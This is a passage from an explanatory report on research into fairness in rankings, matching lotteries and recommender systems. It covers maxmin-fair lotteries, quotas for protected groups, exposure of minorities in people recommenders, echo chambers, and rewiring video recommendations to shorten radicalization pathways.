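A lottery is *maxmin-fair* if nobody's chance can rise without lowering the chance of someone who is equally or worse off. Such a lottery gives the worst-off person the best possible chance, then does the same for the second worst-off, and so on. The idea goes back to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities should benefit the least advantaged.

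To find the chances, one looks for the group of people with the fewest suitable jobs per head:

$$\text{lowest chance} = \min_{S} \frac{\text{number of jobs that suit someone in } S}{\text{number of people in } S}$$

Here $S$ ranges over all groups of applicants. Anna and Ben have one job between them, so each has a chance of 1/2. The algorithm reserves that job for them, removes Anna, Ben and the job from the problem, and repeats the search, which gives Carla a chance of 1. If Anna were also suitable for job 2, the tightest group would be all three people with two jobs between them, and each would have a chance of 2/3. Finally, the algorithm turns the chances into a lottery over complete assignments.

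García-Soriano and Bonchi prove that every assignment in the lottery fills as many jobs as possible, so fairness costs nothing in jobs filled. For applicants and jobs the result coincides with a mechanism that the economists Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin had already described. But the known algorithms for that mechanism took exponential time, which rules out large problems. The new one has an expected running time of

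$$O\big((|V|^2 + |E|\,|V|^{2/3})(\log |V|)^2\big)$$

where $|V|$ is the number of people and jobs and $|E|$ the number of suitable pairs. On the network that took longest, with about 40 million nodes and 141 million links, it needed 38 minutes on a dual-core processor. A standard matching program with no concern for fairness took 52 seconds.

A simpler lottery does almost as well on average. It puts the applicants in random order and admits each one who can still be matched. In a network of films and actors, both lotteries matched the same share overall, but the worst-off 1% had an average chance of being matched of 18.9% with the maxmin-fair lottery and 14.7% with the simpler one. Whether this gain justifies the more complicated method depends on how much one cares about the worst-off. The tests used networks such as films and actors or users and online groups, so they provide little evidence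 of how large the gain would be in a real labour market.

### Maxmin-fair ranking

Rankings are harder because people care about their exact place, and a quota restricts which rankings are valid. The 2021 paper measures each person's gain or loss from a ranking as the value of their new place minus the value of the place their score would have earned. In the simplest version, this is the number of places gained or lost.

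For the four men and four women, the paper gives a lottery over four valid rankings in which each man loses 0.75 places on average. The total cost of the quota is still three places, but all the men now share it equally. (One of the printed rankings seems to have its last two people the wrong way round. As printed, M4 would lose 1.25 places.)

There are far too many valid rankings to list, so the algorithm builds the lottery step by step. Roughly, it works like this when the quota only sets upper limits for each group:

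1. Every person gets a weight. A simple routine goes down the list and gives each place to the person with the highest weight whom the quota allows there.
2. The program raises the weights of people who have done badly on average in the rankings so far, and runs the routine again to get a ranking that favours them.
3. It chooses probabilities for the rankings that make the worst-off person's average as high as possible. It then fixes the averages of those who can't do any better and repeats the process for the rest.

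García-Soriano and Bonchi prove that an exact version runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The proof covers any problem where a program can quickly find the best solution for a given set of weights, so it applies well beyond rankings. With two groups, the lottery also has the smallest possible gap between the people who gain most on average and those who lose most.

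The experiments used a faster approximate version. One dataset contained the 1,000 top-scoring men and the 1,000 top-scoring women from the 2009 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Only four women were in the top 100. With a quota of roughly 30% women in every prefix, the worst-off person lost 358 places in the best single ranking and 186 places on average in the lottery. Among 1,000 applicants to US law schools, where scores differed much less by gender, the losses were 10 and 5.5 places. Ranking quality fell by about 0.9% in the Indian data and hardly at all in the American data. No run took more than an hour.

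The smallest worst-case loss any valid ranking can achieve is 358 places, so somebody loses at least that many in every ranking the lottery might draw. The lottery halves the worst expected loss by spreading the risk of being that person.

### What the proofs leave open

These proofs do not determine $p$, which the user of FA\*IR is expected to supply from a law or a voluntary commitment. Zehlike and her co-authors mention the US goal of 12% workers with disabilities in federal agencies and the Spanish rule that at least 40% of candidates in larger voting districts must be women. *Fairness in Ranking*, a survey by Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022), argues more generally that fairness is never purely technical and always rests on a set of values.

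Fair-ranking methods also require someone to choose the protected groups, and most still consider only one attribute at a time, according to *A Tutorial On Intersectionality in Fair Rankings* (2025). Pastor and Bonchi (2024), in *Intersectional fair ranking via subgroup divergence*, show that this can hide differences between subgroups. In a dataset of US law students, women scored 0.5 points below the overall average on the admission test, but white women scored 0.5 points above it, African-American women 7.7 below and African-American men 6.8 below. A quota for women would help white women, who already score above average, partly at the expense of African-American men.

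Eliana Pastor, of Turin Polytechnic, and Bonchi, by then at CENTAI, developed a method that finds the subgroups with significantly low average scores and adjusts the ranking in their favour, without anyone having to set a quota. The method assumes that no subgroup is more skilled than another, so any significant gap in scores is a sign of bias. This assumption is also a value judgement, or at least an empirical claim that the data can't confirm.

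Biased scores are a problem for all of this work. If bias lowers every woman's score by the same amount, the order among the women is still right, and a minimum share can correct much of the damage. If it lowers mothers' scores more than other women's, FA\*IR will keep the wrong order among the women. For their lotteries, García-Soriano and Bonchi measure each person's loss against the original ranking by score. But they also cite a result that, in a certain model, group quotas can remove the bias hidden in scores. If the quota has only corrected a bias, M4 never deserved his old place, and it's unclear why anyone should compensate him.

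Scores can also come from people's judgements about which of two candidates is better. Antonio Ferrara's doctoral thesis at Graz University of Technology, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), includes methods for ranking from such comparisons when they may be biased, and for combining several rankings fairly. Ferrara, a co-author of the Condor audit method, argues that rankings often turn human prejudice into systematic disadvantage, and that any remedy must also address how merit is inferred. He thanks Bonchi for guidance in the final years of his doctorate, as well as colleagues at CENTAI and GESIS, a German social science institute, so this work belongs to CENTAI and its partners rather than to ISI.

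Suppose reviewers compare pairs of proposals, one by a man and one by a woman, and prefer the man's 60% of the time. They may be prejudiced, or the men's proposals may be better. The comparisons would look the same either way, so a method that corrects for bias needs an outside assumption, such as equal average quality in both groups.

It is also uncertain whether people would accept a lottery. García-Soriano and Bonchi suggest publishing all possible solutions with their probabilities, so that anyone can check their chances before a public draw. For matching, the number of solutions never has to exceed the number of applicants, but the film network still needed 13,762 solutions. On a recruiting platform, where the same search runs thousands of times, the program can draw a new ranking for each search, so everyone's actual exposure will approach the fair average.

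In the lottery for the four men and four women, M4, who scored 0.73, comes first with probability 3/16, ahead of M1, who scored 0.97. FA\*IR never ranks a man above another man with a higher score. The lottery respects merit within a group only on average, but university admission happens once. If M4 comes first, M1 will have had a fair chance but may still feel that the university has treated him arbitrarily.

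## Measuring and reducing bias in recommender systems and social networks

A recommender system ranks people or items separately for each user and learns from how users responded to its earlier suggestions, so a small bias can grow from one round to the next without anyone deciding to discriminate. Bonchi and his colleagues studied this mainly through simulations, and in one case through a commercial platform's internal records.

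### Homophily and the visibility of minorities

People recommenders, such as Facebook's "People You May Know", influence who gets attention on a social network. Fabbri, Bonchi and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Homophily on Disparate Visibility of Minorities*, examined what happens to a minority when people prefer contacts like themselves. Visibility is *disparate* when the recommendations favour one group out of proportion to its size. The researchers measure the homophily of a group $i$ as

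$$h_i = \frac{\text{links from group } i \text{ to its own members}}{\text{all links from group } i} - s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the group's share of all users. A group with a positive $h_i$ is homophilic. If $h_i$ is negative the group is heterophilic, which means that its members link to the other group more than chance would predict.

The researchers used data from the Spanish social network Tuenti, and then varied the size and homophily of the minority in synthetic networks. The minority received more than its share of the recommendations if it was homophilic, and less if it wasn't.

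That study covered a single round of recommendations. Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2022), in *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*, simulated twenty:

1. The algorithm learns from the current network.
2. The program picks 20% of the users at random and suggests three friends of friends to each.
3. The simulated users accept about one suggestion per list. Accepted links join the network, and rejected ones never come back.
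4. The algorithm learns from the enlarged network, and the next round begins.

The starting network had 500,000 Tuenti users and 2.8 million links. The researchers split the users at age 16 into a majority and a 30% minority, then relabelled users and redirected links to make four variants. They compared four algorithms. ALS (alternating least squares) infers hidden preferences from existing links, as a film recommender does from viewing histories. SALSA, the basis of Twitter's recommender, uses random walks. The Adamic-Adar method counts shared contacts, giving less weight to popular ones, and the last algorithm picks friends of friends at random.

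Fabbri and colleagues define exposure as the minority's share of all suggestions in a round. Exposure fell below the minority's share of users only in the variant with a heterophilic minority. When the minority was homophilic, its advantage grew quickly and then levelled off with ALS, but was still growing after twenty rounds with SALSA. The other two algorithms had much weaker effects.

A rough calculation shows where the advantage comes from. Suppose everyone has the same number of links and the program suggests a random friend of a friend. In the four variants, the minority would make up these shares of the suggestions:

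| Variant | Minority's share of users | Share of all suggestions | Shown to majority users | Shown to minority users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small homophilic minority | 10% | 16% | 14% | 30% |
| Large homophilic minority | 45% | 79% | 68% | 93% |
| Heterophilic minority | 30% | 24% | 23% | 29% |
| Both groups homophilic | 30% | 37% | 18% | 82% |

In the last row, 90% of each group's links stay within the group. The minority gets more than its share of suggestions overall, but only because its members are so often suggested to one another. They make up just 18% of the suggestions that majority users see. A total count of suggestions can therefore make a minority look favoured when most users rarely see its members.

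When a group gains exposure, few of its members benefit. With ALS and SALSA, the most-followed 1% of the small homophilic minority had more than three quarters of the exposure after five rounds. Follower counts also became more unequal within the majority.

In the simulation, the recommender adds about two million links to the original 2.8 million, and users never add or drop contacts on their own. The researchers tried several rules for accepting suggestions, such as always taking the first one or choosing at random, and found little difference. But none of the rules made users more likely to accept someone from their own group, which is the behaviour most likely to affect the results.

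Other simulations give less favourable results for homophilic minorities. One set from 2022, part of Ferrara's thesis, measures visibility as the minority's share of the top 10% of users by PageRank. When both groups were homophilic, larger minorities lost visibility under most of the algorithms. *Minorities in networks and algorithms* (2022) describes a model of a growing network in which minorities have the fewest links when homophily is moderate and regain links as it rises further. So it matters whether visibility means being suggested often, being central or having many contacts. Potka et al. (2024) place the studies by Fabbri and Ferrara in a growing literature on how link recommenders change networks over time.

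### Room rentals in Barcelona

*Comparing Equity and Effectiveness of Different Algorithms* (Solans, Fabbri and colleagues, 2021) draws on full access to the records of an unnamed company that matches people who have a spare room (listers) with people who want one (seekers). The data cover 4.3 million recommendations and 61,997 users in Barcelona between January 2017 and June 2019. Bonchi was the only author at ISI, and the EU project SoBigData++ partly funded the study.

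A lister sees about twenty seekers and sends requests to some of them. If a seeker accepts, the two can chat and arrange a viewing. The company always included some randomly chosen seekers in the lists, which gave the researchers a baseline for the five machine-learning models the company used over the years. The last column below, calculated from the published percentages, gives the approximate number of seekers whose profiles contained a phrase such as "gay-friendly".

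| Model | Main feature or aim | Recommendations that led to a request | "Gay-friendly" seekers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | No prediction | 19% | 39 |
| Collaborative filtering | Predicts requests | 23% | 3 |
| Matrix factorization | Adds features of the room | 22% | 63 |
| XGB-1 | Predicts requests | 20% | 10 |
| XGB-2 | Predicts accepted requests | 36% | 37 |
| XGB-3 | Predicts matches that end in a rental | 26% | 26 |

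On average, the models' lists had a ranking quality (nDCG) of 0.49, compared with 0.42 for random lists, but quality fell by 2.3% for "gay-friendly" listers. Matrix factorization had the smallest differences between groups and was the only model that beat random lists for listers who spoke languages other than Catalan, Spanish, English or Italian. But at the next stage, for nearly every group, seekers accepted a smaller share of requests under matrix factorization than under the random baseline.

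For listers, the more accurate models also tended to have smaller gaps in quality between groups. For seekers, Solans and colleagues compared each group's exposure with how often listers contacted its members after seeing them, and found that the mismatch grew slightly as accuracy improved. The models also concentrated exposure on a small number of seekers. Rents for accepted rooms hardly changed, at about €415 a month under the baseline and €425 under the models, so any harm came from not finding a room rather than from paying more.

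The researchers conclude that the recommender further reduced the chances of certain minorities. For the smallest groups, that conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because a difference between 3 seekers and 26 could easily be due to chance. The company also used the models at different times, and later models were trained on behaviour that earlier ones had influenced. The general finding about concentrated exposure is better supported.

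Part of any gap may come from the listers' own choices. The study cites an experiment by Barcelona's city hall, which found that LGBTQ flat-hunters and people with Arabic-sounding names were less likely to get a viewing. A recommender that learns from such choices will tend to repeat them.

### FaiRecSys

Edizel, Bonchi and colleagues (2020), in *FaiRecSys*, found this kind of repetition on Reddit. Bonchi and André Panisson were at ISI, and their three co-authors worked in Barcelona and at the Open University in Israel. The team trained a recommender on the forums in which users had commented, without giving it anyone's gender. Women were 90% of the commenters in a make-up forum but 97% of the users to whom the system recommended it. In a forum on computing careers, men were 84% of the commenters but 90% of the users who received the recommendation. The system exaggerated the imbalance in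 95% of the forums popular with women and 87% of those popular with men.

FaiRecSys corrects the recommendations after training, as FA\*IR does with rankings. Its fairness condition is that nobody should be able to guess a user's gender reliably from the recommendations. The researchers measure the quality of a guess by its balanced error rate:

$$\text{BER} = \frac{P(\text{guess woman} \mid \text{man}) + P(\text{guess man} \mid \text{woman})}{2}$$

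Recommendations are *ε-fair* if every way of guessing a user's gender from them has an error rate above $\varepsilon$. Tossing a coin has an error rate of 1/2, so an $\varepsilon$ close to 1/2 is a strict requirement. Edizel and colleagues prove that it is enough to check one method, which guesses, for each distinct list of recommendations, the gender that receives it relatively more often.

Suppose a site has 100 men, 100 women and two possible lists of recommendations. List A goes to 80 women and 30 men, and everyone else gets list B. The most accurate way to guess a user's gender from their list is to guess "woman" for A and "man" for B. This is wrong for 30% of the men and 20% of the women, so the error rate is 25%. To raise it above 40%, the site must switch the lists of at least 31 users. The *price of fairness* is this minimum amount of change, which one can count in users affected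 or in single recommendations replaced.

This quantity does not directly measure lost accuracy. Replacing someone's tenth-best recommendation with the eleventh-best may do no harm, but replacing the best one might. The researchers expect some loss of usefulness and offer the method as a way to keep that loss small for a chosen $\varepsilon$.

Under this definition, even lists drawn at random fail the test if every user receives a different one, because the guessing method can memorize which list belongs to a man and which to a woman and make no errors. With ten recommendations from many forums, many lists will be unique, so the condition can penalize personalization as well as gender bias.

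### Echo chambers and polarization

Polarization and unfairness to a group can occur separately. If two equally large political camps see only their own side, the network is polarized, but each camp has half of the exposure. In the simulations by Fabbri and his co-authors, the heterophilic minority lost exposure even though it had plenty of contact with the majority. Remedies for the two problems can conflict, because suggesting more contacts from the other side weakens the homophily that gave some minorities extra exposure.

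*The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization* (Cinus, Minici and colleagues, 2022) simulated how recommendations affect opinions. Federico Cinus, Corrado Monti and Bonchi were at ISI, and Marco Minici was at Italy's National Research Council and the University of Pisa. Each network had 400 people in several communities, and everyone had an opinion between 0 and 1. The researchers varied how often people shared their community's opinion (homophily) and how many links stayed inside communities (modularity).

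At each step, a person interacts with an existing contact or receives a suggestion. Anyone who accepts a suggestion also drops a randomly chosen old contact, because attention is limited. In one model of opinion, the first person moves a fifth of the way towards the second, but only if their opinions differ by less than 0.2. Someone at 0.5 who talks to someone at 0.6 moves to 0.52. In the other model, people exchange evidence about a fact, such as whether a new drug works better than an old one.

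The researchers ran 500 simulations for each setting and compared the results with runs that had no recommender. To detect echo chambers, they measured the correlation between people's opinions and the average opinion of their contacts. They measured polarization with a random-walk score:

$$\text{RWC} = P_{XX}P_{YY} - P_{XY}P_{YX}$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are the groups of people with opinions below and above 0.5, and $P_{XY}$ is the probability that a walk ending in $Y$ began in $X$. A score near 1 means walks almost never cross between the two groups.

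Every recommender tested strengthened echo chambers when more than half of the people shared their community's opinion and fewer than about 30% of links stayed inside communities. In networks that were already divided, the effect was negligible or reversed. The effect on polarization depended more on the algorithm, with Personalized PageRank and SALSA increasing it in most networks and a method based on shared contacts usually reducing it slightly.

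In a homophilic but well-mixed network, personalized PageRank raised the correlation by only 0.08 in the first opinion model and 0.02 in the second. When people were more likely to drop contacts they disagreed with, the increases were 0.76 and 0.42. The assumption about unfollowing mattered far more than the recommender alone. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes another simulation in which people gave more weight to opinions like their own. When this tendency was strong, polarization rose less with recommenders than without them.

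Cinus and colleagues also tried replacing some of the suggestions with random people, popular people or people with different opinions. Suggesting people with different opinions worked best, and replacing a small share of the suggestions was enough to reverse the recommender's effect. They acknowledge that real users may be unlikely to follow someone who disagrees with them.

Evidence from real platforms was mixed when they wrote. They cite a 2015 study of Facebook in which algorithmic ranking exposed users to more diverse views, and a 2021 study that found echo chambers on Facebook but not on Reddit. Simulation has remained common, and *Segregation Before Polarization* (2026), on recommendation strategies and echo chambers, also relies on simulated users. Simulations can isolate a mechanism, but they can't establish how strong it is on a platform in 2026.

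Cinus and his co-authors point out that one usually can't observe the same users with and without a recommender. The Barcelona company came close by keeping its random baseline running for years. A social network could do something similar, although a clean comparison would be harder because each new link also changes what other users see.

### Rewiring video recommendations

Content recommendations can also keep people among extreme views. Fabbri, Wang and colleagues (2022) study this problem in *Rewiring What-to-Watch-Next Recommendations to Reduce Radicalization Pathways*, on which Bonchi was again the only author at ISI. They represent a video site as a graph in which each video is labelled "harmful" or "neutral" and links to the same number of recommended videos. Viewers in the model follow links at random, with a higher chance of following those near the top of a list.

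The *segregation score* of a harmful video is the expected number of steps from it to the first neutral one. For all harmful videos together, the scores are

$$\mathbf{z} = (\mathbf{I} - \mathbf{M})^{-1}\mathbf{1}$$

where $\mathbf{M}$ holds the probabilities of moving from one harmful video to another, $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Suppose videos A and B lead to each other 90% of the time and to a neutral video 10% of the time. Both have a score of 10. If the site replaces A's link to B with a link to a neutral video, A's score falls to 1 and B's to 1.9.

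The optimization problem is to choose $k$ such replacements that make the highest score in the graph as low as possible. Each new video takes the old one's place in the list, and the nDCG of every list must stay above a chosen threshold. Fabbri and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, and that finding a solution guaranteed to be within any fixed factor of the best is also NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can do either efficiently for every large case.

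The best single replacement is easier to find. If the program replaces a link from $u$ to $v$ that viewers follow with probability $p$, the score of a harmful video $h$ falls by

$$\frac{f_{hu}\, z_v}{1/p + f_{vu}}$$

where $f_{hu}$ is the expected number of visits to $u$ by a viewer who starts at $h$. The heuristic uses this formula to find the best replacement, updates the scores and repeats the search $k$ times. It has no guarantee of finding the best set of $k$ replacements.

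The researchers tested it on graphs of up to 105,143 YouTube videos and on four months of news articles, where "harmful" meant unreliable. They kept the nDCG of every list, a measure of ranking quality, at 0.9 or more. With ten recommendations per video, 50 replacements cut the highest YouTube score by nearly 80%. With five per video, ten replacements cut it by over 40%, but progress stopped after about 30 because no useful replacement met the nDCG limit. In the news graphs, 20 replacements cut the highest score by at least 60%. An existing method, RePBubLik, did less well and couldn't finish on the larger YouTube graphs within 24 hours.

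These are large effects for so few changes, partly because the target is the single worst score. In the YouTube graphs with ten recommendations, that score began at about 718, so an 80% cut still leaves over 140 harmful videos in a row. Real viewers would search for something else or close the site long before that. More encouragingly, the scores of other harmful videos also fell.

The method also depends on who assigns the labels. The researchers counted videos from the "alt-right", the "alt-lite" and the "intellectual dark web" as harmful, although these differ considerably, and they acknowledge that two labels are often too few. They also assume a fixed graph. On a site that keeps updating its recommendations based on what viewers watch, the old links could return if people ignored the new neutral ones.
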